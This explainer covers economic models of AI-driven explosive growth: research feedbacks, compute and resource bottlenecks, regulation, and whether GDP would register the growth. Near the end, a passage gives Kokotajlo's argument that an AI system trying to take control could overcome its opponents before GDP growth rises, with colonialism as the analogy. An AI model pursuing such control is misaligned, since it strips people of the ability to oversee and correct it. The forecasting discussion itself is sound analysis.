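*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, questions whether technology improves by a steady percentage. It cites the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity has tended to rise by a constant amount each year, and concludes that AI would speed up growth only temporarily. That conclusion doesn't hold in an economy limited by capital. If 1/v rose each year by 2% of today's value, growth in the example would still climb from 17% to 28% in 30 years, compared with 33% if the improvements compounded.

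### Automated research and diminishing returns

If AI can do the work of researchers, the supply of research can grow as fast as the supply of machines. Whether technology then improves faster depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for this:

growth of technology = constant × R^λ / A^β

Here R is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder each further improvement gets. For technology to keep improving at the same rate, R has to rise β/λ percent for every 1% rise in A.

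Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about one third for the US economy. At that value, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Automating research can't supply that many researchers if people still have to do all the production. When technology doubles, output and the number of machines also roughly double, so there are only about twice as many artificial researchers, and progress slows if the population is constant.

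Automating production as well makes a large difference, because the economy can then build more machines without waiting for better technology. Let α be the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can build. When technology improves by 1%, the capital stock eventually grows by 1/(1 − α) percent. If machines do the research, growth keeps speeding up when

λ/(1 − α) > β

With an α of one third, doubling technology raises the capital stock 2.8-fold, which is not enough, since the threshold is an α of about two thirds. The Foundation for American Innovation essay reports that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a threshold of 0.68 from Bloom and colleagues' more exact figure of 0.32 for λ/β. In the min model with free labour, α is 1, so the condition holds however strong the diminishing returns are.

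Suppose a fixed share of the example country's machines does research, λ is 1, β is 3, and 1/v at first improves 2% a year. With a saving rate of 60%, growth rises from 17% to about 27% after ten years and 68% after 20. In the model, growth becomes infinite before year 30, which is impossible in a real economy. Output rises about eightfold in the four years before the first year in which it doubles, so this is another slow takeoff.

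The essay's strongest objection is to the figure of 0.32. It predicts that returns to research will fall towards zero as AI multiplies the number of researchers, unless there is a major breakthrough. Nobody has data on research at that scale. Trammell and Korinek give reasons to think the figure is too low. The average ability of researchers has probably fallen as their number has grown, a problem that running many copies of the best AI system could avoid. Correcting for this raises the estimate of λ/β to about 0.6. They also calculate a value of about 5 for computer chips and more than 1 for AI software, though both figures assume that these fields gained nothing from research in other fields.

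The number of researchers could grow quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers if AI were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has doubled about every ten months. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, which limits how much extra researchers can speed up progress. Companies may also lose interest in developing products that a rival will make obsolete within weeks.

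### Feedback between industries

The equation above treats all research as a single activity, although better AI software doesn't by itself improve an excavator. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one can make research in the others more productive. For instance, better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more artificial researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. They find that growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. (They call this "explosive" growth, whatever its rate, so the term doesn't refer to the 30% threshold.)

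In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. That date depends on trends continuing far beyond anything observed. The more useful result is that, once software research is fully automated, a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to connect rapid progress in AI with the rest of the economy.

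In the min model, AI research that improved only AI would make AI labour cheaper but leave v unchanged. This would add little to growth once AI labour is already cheap. An explosion in AI capability would then leave GDP growing at nearly the same rate, unless the better AI also designed better machines and factories.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* described the same tension between automation and bottlenecks in the whole economy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to AI research by separating two kinds of progress. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology increases the research done per unit of computing power by η percent and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ percent.

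If research tasks are perfect complements, the amount of research that people doing the remaining tasks can support is proportional to A^μ, and the amount that a fixed stock of computers can support is proportional to A^η. The smaller of these amounts limits research, so when λ equals 1, progress accelerates only if both μ and η are larger than β. Making AI ten times cheaper to run wouldn't help if researchers still had to choose every experiment themselves.

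### Computing power as a bottleneck in research

Research may also be limited by the scarcer of its inputs, in this case researchers and computing power. AI developers test ideas by training models, so a million artificial researchers without the computing power to run experiments might discover very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily researchers can replace computing power, assuming that the stock of computers stays fixed while AI software improves.

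If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is λ > β, which they consider possible. If it is below 1, computing power eventually limits research, and an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

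They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. Taken at face value, this elasticity of 2.6 means that researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

The result reverses if what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the best current models. Computing became cheaper, but models grew so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity is then −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value that gives the min function.

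The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they set it at one third of training computing everywhere, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but allowing for model size should not have changed it if it were correctly specified. Small experiments that reliably predict the results of large ones would ease the shortage, provided they became more reliable over time.

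Whitfill and Wu assume a fixed stock of computers, which suits an explosion that takes months. Over several years, an automated economy can build more computers. The research example above already requires this, since its research effort grows only as fast as its capital. But if every experiment has to grow in proportion to the stock of computers, the number of experiments stays the same, and diminishing returns slow progress.

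In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strong the feedback in AI research is now. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without more people or computing power. For that to happen, more efficient algorithms have to make AI more capable, and more capable AI has to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

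Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback between AI progress and AI research to sustain itself. Reports from AI engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. This rough estimate is below the threshold, but the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. They say shortages of human judgement, data or computing power for several uses could weaken it again. They also warn that AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work.

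### A third scarce input

Suppose now that production also needs a natural resource, such as land or energy. Let N be the amount available each year and n the amount needed for one dollar of output:

Y = min(K/v, L, N/n)

If labour is plentiful, output grows with capital until it reaches N/n. From then on, extra machines stand idle for lack of the resource, and output grows at

growth of N + rate at which n falls

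Suppose the example country has enough of the resource for ten times its present output, the supply grows 1% a year, and n stays the same. With a saving rate of 60%, output grows 15% a year for about 16 years and reaches $1.2 trillion. Growth then drops to 1% a year, however much people save and however good AI becomes. If the country had enough of the resource for a hundred times its present output, the drop would come in year 33.

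A resource shortage could also prevent a fast takeoff. If AI labour triples every year and there are enough machines, output first doubles within a single year when it rises from about two to four times its old level. If a resource could support only three times the old level, growth would stop halfway through that doubling.

Trammell and Korinek study a softer case in which machines can partly replace land and the elasticity of substitution is 1. Land keeps a constant 5% of income, so α is 0.95. With land fixed, growth settles at

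growth of technology / (1 − α)

If technology improves 1% a year, long-run growth after automation is 20% a year. Before automation, when capital received a third of income and population was constant, the same formula gave 1.5%. Automation therefore raises long-run growth about 13-fold, even though the amount of land never increases. If technology stopped improving, growth would gradually fall to zero.

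Growth can take a very long time to approach its long-run rate. With a saving rate of 60%, the example country grows about 15% a year at first and slowly approaches 20%. If it saves only 24%, growth starts at just under 4% and takes about 86 years to reach 10%.

This case also answers another objection in the essay, that growth driven by capital alone depends on a "knife-edge" in which α is exactly 1, and that diminishing returns eventually dominate if α is even slightly lower. That is true if technology doesn't improve. But with an α of 0.95, doubling the capital stock lowers output per dollar of capital by only 3.4%, so diminishing returns have little effect over the first few doublings.

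### How far away are the limits?

Trammell and Korinek think a hard resource limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. They point out that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising noticeably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could keep mining and refining them.

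A 5,000-fold increase in energy use is only a little over 12 doublings. If energy use rose with output, it would reach that limit in 284 years at 3% growth, 57 years at 15%, and 12 years if output doubled annually. Reaching it would require covering the whole planet, oceans included, with perfect solar panels, which no one could do. If people could use 1% of the sunlight, the limit would be a 50-fold increase, which an economy that doubled every year would reach in under six years.

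Even this lower limit still allows a fast takeoff. In the first few years, the main difficulty would be a shortage of capital, because panels, mines and power lines take time to build. The input-output calculations above already include much of the cost of building them.

The 5% share of income is weaker evidence than the physical quantities. In the min model, an input that isn't scarce earns nothing until it starts to limit output, so a low share is what we would expect before a shortage. With partial substitution, the change is more gradual but can still be large. The table applies the constant-elasticity function to a resource that now receives 5% of income and whose quantity never increases.

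| σ between the resource and everything else | Output when everything else rises 10-fold | 100-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 60 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 79 | no limit |

When σ is 0.5, the resource's share of income rises from 5% to 34% after the tenfold increase and to 84% after the hundredfold one.

Trammell and Korinek make much the same point. Estimates of how easily other inputs can replace energy are often far below 1 over short periods and rise over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek take this as a sign that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use fewer resources. In that case, an automated economy would eventually grow only as fast as it learned to save resources, and growth would slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. They still expect a substantial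 period of acceleration first, because the resource share would have to rise a long way before it slowed growth.

The short-run values matter most for a takeoff lasting a few years. A σ of 0.25 would let output rise 2.7-fold, which is less than two doublings. But the low estimates come from economies that had little reason to prepare for a huge increase in energy use, and investors who expected one could build power stations in advance.

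The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the essay, argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Even at 3.5% growth a year, GDP would reach that level in a century. At 30% a year it would take 13 years, so people would have to find replacements for those resources about eight times as fast.

### Regulation as a limit on inputs

Governments can make an input scarce even when it is naturally plentiful. A desert may have room for thousands of solar farms, but only those with permits can produce electricity. In the min model, permitted sites act as the third input. If governments approved only enough new sites for production capacity to grow 5% a year, output could grow no faster than 5% a year once companies had filled the existing sites.

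Slow approval would restrain growth less than a 5% limit on new sites. If permits were unlimited but all new capital had to wait two years for one, growth that would otherwise be 60% a year would fall to about 32%, which is still explosive. The 5% limit would hold the economy back for as long as it lasted.

The essay argues that present institutions could not survive even a fraction of the growth Erdil and Besiroglu consider possible. It says that growth which overcame regulation would mean widespread violations of property rights and a change of regime. Erdil and Besiroglu's main precedent is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year, but the essay argues that China started from a much lower income. Neither side has evidence from a rich country growing at such rates. Cunningham and colleagues also think politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI after the technical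 conditions for acceleration are met.

National rules slow world growth more when more countries adopt them. Suppose countries with 90% of world output hold their growth to 3% a year, while the rest allow automated production and grow at 55%, the rate for a v of 1 and a saving rate of 60%. World output doubles in about 4.2 years, and the permissive countries then produce about half of it. This assumes they can get all the chips, minerals and energy they need. If the other countries controlled one of these and refused to sell it, their rules would limit growth everywhere.

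## Would the growth show up in GDP?

GDP is easy to measure in the min model because the economy produces only one good. A real economy produces excavators, haircuts and thousands of other things, so statisticians use prices to decide how many haircuts count as much as one excavator. Automation could make excavators very cheap while haircuts cost as much as before. The measured growth rate would then depend heavily on which year's prices the statisticians used.

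### How statisticians calculate real GDP

The traditional method values every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 using several base years. The economy grew 4.5% at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices, and 37.4% at 1970 prices, which would count as explosive growth. Americans bought the same things in all three calculations, but computing power cost far more in 1970, so the computers they bought in 1998 dominate the total at 1970 prices.

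Since 1996, American statisticians have updated the prices every year. They calculate each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, and take the geometric average of the two. They then link the yearly growth rates into a chain. To a close approximation,

growth of real GDP = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

Charles Jones (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 2002) describes an economy that makes only computers and oranges. People spend half their income on each, the number of computers grows 10% a year, and the number of oranges never changes. If GDP is measured at base-year prices, its growth rate climbs towards 10% as oranges' share of GDP falls towards zero, even though people still spend half their income on them. If GDP is measured at updated prices, growth stays at 5%.

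### Goods that double while services stay the same

Suppose the example country spends $50 billion a year on machine-made goods and $50 billion on services that only people can provide, such as live concerts. The output of goods doubles every year, while the output of services stays fixed. People want the two in nearly fixed proportions, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Each time the output of goods doubles, their price relative to services has to fall to a sixteenth of its previous level before people will buy them all. The ratio of spending on goods to spending on services therefore falls to an eighth of its previous level.

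| Year | Growth of goods | Growth of services | GDP growth at original prices | GDP growth at updated prices | Services' share of spending at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 26% | 89% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 67% | 6% | 98% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 89% | 0.1% | 99.98% |

After four years, GDP is $850 billion at the original prices and about $135 billion at updated prices. The original prices are what people paid when goods were scarce. With 16 times as many goods, people would give up hardly any concerts to get more, so goods count for much less at updated prices.

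Measuring GDP at old prices can also exaggerate how much life has changed. The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of inventing a cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it. GDP measured at this year's prices, when caviar is still expensive, might rise enormously even though the world would look much the same.

Economists call the slowdown in the table Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. Industries that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, so they increasingly determine the growth of the whole economy. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti study have the same effect within production. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports that Jones has applied the idea to research, where the hardest steps to improve hold back the rest.

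The slowdown depends on how willing people are to replace services with goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, GDP growth at updated prices would start at 34% and fall to about 4% in the fifth year. With an elasticity of 1, as in the example of computers and oranges, growth would stay at 41%.

GDP also includes investment, which the table leaves out. Suppose people save 60% of their income and spend it on new machines, the number of machines they buy doubles every year, and nothing else grows. GDP at updated prices then grows 51% a year. If they save 24%, it grows 19%. The high saving that rapid growth requires would therefore make the growth show up in GDP. But this assumes that people keep spending 60% of their income on machines as machines become cheaper relative to concerts. We can't test this assumption with the one-good model, because in it the price of machines relative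 to consumption is fixed.

### New goods after full automation

Cost disease usually requires something that machines can't make. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP growth might barely change even if technology advanced many times faster. An earlier example of his shows how this could happen even after machines take over all production.

At first people have only one good, and its quantity grows 2% a year. Each time the quantity doubles, they value an additional unit half as much. A new technology then automates all production and makes a second good possible. Each additional unit of the second good is worth as much to them as the last. For 14 years, the economy's capacity to make both goods grows 30% a year, and people use all the extra capacity to make the new one. GDP also grows 30% a year, and by the end the new good accounts for 66/67 of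 spending.

Productivity in making the old good now doubles every year, while productivity in making the new good stops rising. The old good's price halves whenever its quantity doubles, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5%, a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing 100% a year, although people would be worse off.

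If people can get only so much satisfaction from the old good, GDP growth can fall to zero even as production of the old good accelerates. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give a historical reason to think such limits exist. Nathan Rothschild was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836. An antibiotic probably could have saved him, but more of the goods available at the time could not.

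One reader of Trammell's example replied that it essentially describes cost disease. If the second good had always been available but nobody wanted it until they had enough of the first, GDP growth would slow in the same way, with or without automation. The reader concluded that the result comes from what people want, and that past growth is a reasonable guide to the effect of AI. If some people have unlimited wants, such as a desire to explore other galaxies, GDP should still grow rapidly.

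Trammell accepted the term "cost disease" for the effect but disagreed that the past is a good guide. Trammell argued that automation and new goods would tend to arrive together, since the same technology would probably bring both. The reader doubted that full automation would bring many goods that people couldn't produce at all without it.

The example shows that slow GDP growth is possible, but Trammell doesn't claim it is likely. He would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation. He also notes that new goods could speed up GDP growth if their production grew faster than average. He still thinks advanced AI will probably push growth above the 10% a year that some East Asian economies reached.

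### Counting physical output

The input-output calculations avoid some of these problems by measuring physical production. Binder doesn't convert the results into GDP, because the conversion depends on prices, and goods would become exponentially cheaper once machines made everything. Binder also thinks physical output is a better guide than GDP to military power, employment and material abundance. For example, an army with twice as many drones is stronger even if each drone costs half as much.

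*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also discusses industrial expansion in physical terms, and mentions cost disease and new products as reasons GDP could be hard to interpret.

Measuring physical output requires weights too, since tons of steel can't be added directly to kilowatt-hours. But when an economy expands at the von Neumann rate, every industry grows equally fast, so any set of weights gives the same growth rate. The choice of weights matters during the first few years, when machinery grows much faster than electricity, and also if we include human services.

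### Models in which automation lowers output

In the examples so far, the economy produces more even when GDP hardly shows it. Some models instead predict that automation could reduce production. Each of them drops an assumption of the min model.

#### Weak demand

The min model assumes that someone buys everything the economy can produce. If workers lose their wages, they may not be able to buy it. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) described investors' fears that consumer demand could dry up, since one person's spending is another person's income.

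In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas illustrates the argument with an island that has 100 workers and 10 owners of capital. Machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking, so the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, which comes to 200 units for all the owners.

Imas then works out a numerical version, in which

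output = baseline consumption / (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

In a simple example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar. With baseline consumption, the part that doesn't depend on income, at 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5% and lowers prices by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

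Whether output falls depends heavily on the assumption that people want little more than they already have. If lower prices doubled baseline consumption, workers' share of income would have to drop below about 6% for output to fall. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so the world as a whole is far from having enough.

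The calculation also leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, output can stay at its old level only if investment rises above half of output, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more investments become profitable. In the min model, free labour makes those investments profitable, and the Ramsey rule predicts saving of 74% in the example country. Demand could still fall short for a few years if owners wanted to save more than the value of the machines that makers could supply.

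Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, though weak demand could slow its growth. Output could fall only if AI replaced almost all workers, owners wanted little more than they already had, and governments did nothing. A public fund that paid dividends to everyone, as Alaska's does, would support demand.

#### Falling saving

In the min model with a fixed saving rate, people save the same share of output whoever earns it. Seth Benzell and colleagues drop this assumption in "Robots Are Us", which Imas summarises. In their model, people work when young and live on their savings when old, so only the young save.

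Some people write software, and the rest provide services that machines can't. When software starts to last longer, programmers at first earn more and save more. Old code then piles up and competes with them, so their wages fall. Many switch to services, which lowers wages there too. The young save less, and the country no longer replaces all the capital that wears out.

In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. But if people save a much larger share of their wages, they end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so we can learn little even from the pessimistic case about a takeoff that lasts a few years. Governments and pension funds would also have decades to respond.

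#### Market power

The min model also assumes that firms produce as much as their machines and workers allow. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, replaces competing firms with one that is the only seller and the only employer. The firm can use its capital with workers or with AI alone. AI gradually improves while the amount of capital stays fixed.

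The firm switches to AI when doing so raises its profit, even if it then produces less. With Barkan's numbers, it produces about 95 units before the switch and pays about 43 in wages, leaving 52 to cover profit and the cost of capital. After the switch it produces about 60 units but pays no wages, so it keeps all 60. Output falls by nearly 40% and recovers once AI becomes about 60% more productive than it was at the switch, which might not take long if AI is improving quickly.

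In a real economy with many firms, a competitor could hire the dismissed workers. Barkan says the model is too simple to describe a real economy, and for some values of its parameters output never falls. A later forum post, *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, describes a model without market power in which automation lowers wages and GDP falls temporarily, until machines do all production.

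Without workers, Barkan's firm also has to use a worse production method, in which its capital produces less, so v rises. In the min model, AI labour runs the existing machines at the same v, so replacing workers doesn't reduce output.

### Is GDP a useful measure of takeoff?

Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor measure of AI takeoff even if it tracks production accurately. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could happen before GDP growth speeds up, because that requires companies to put AI to use throughout the economy. An AI system trying to take control would only need to overcome its opponents, which might take much less time.

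Kokotajlo's main historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its long-run trend. Its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect, and it doesn't show how long the gap would be with AI.

New technology can slow growth at first. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's textbook on growth describes how steam engines, electric motors and computers each required costly restructuring before they raised productivity.

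Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo and expected GDP growth to speed up before the point of no return. He thought companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier products, and put them to use before much better AI arrived.

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions such as whether people get warnings and understand the risks. He accepts that GDP is more useful for forecasts and bets because it offers a precise test and his definition doesn't. Trammell also thinks GDP has some value as a proxy. It works best over short periods, when people buy roughly the same kinds of goods, and it has often risen along with living standards. But he told Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", and he now thinks it is much less closely linked to the dangers and benefits of AI than he once believed.

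For the takeoff test, GDP only has to be reliable for the first few doublings. Suppose human services account for a tenth of spending at the start, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and machine-made goods again double every year. GDP at updated prices grows 79% in the first year and still grows 24% in the fifth. This growth is easily visible, but the test would classify the takeoff as slow because GDP never doubles within a year. GDP would double in the first year only if the country made about 2.3 times as many goods as the year before.
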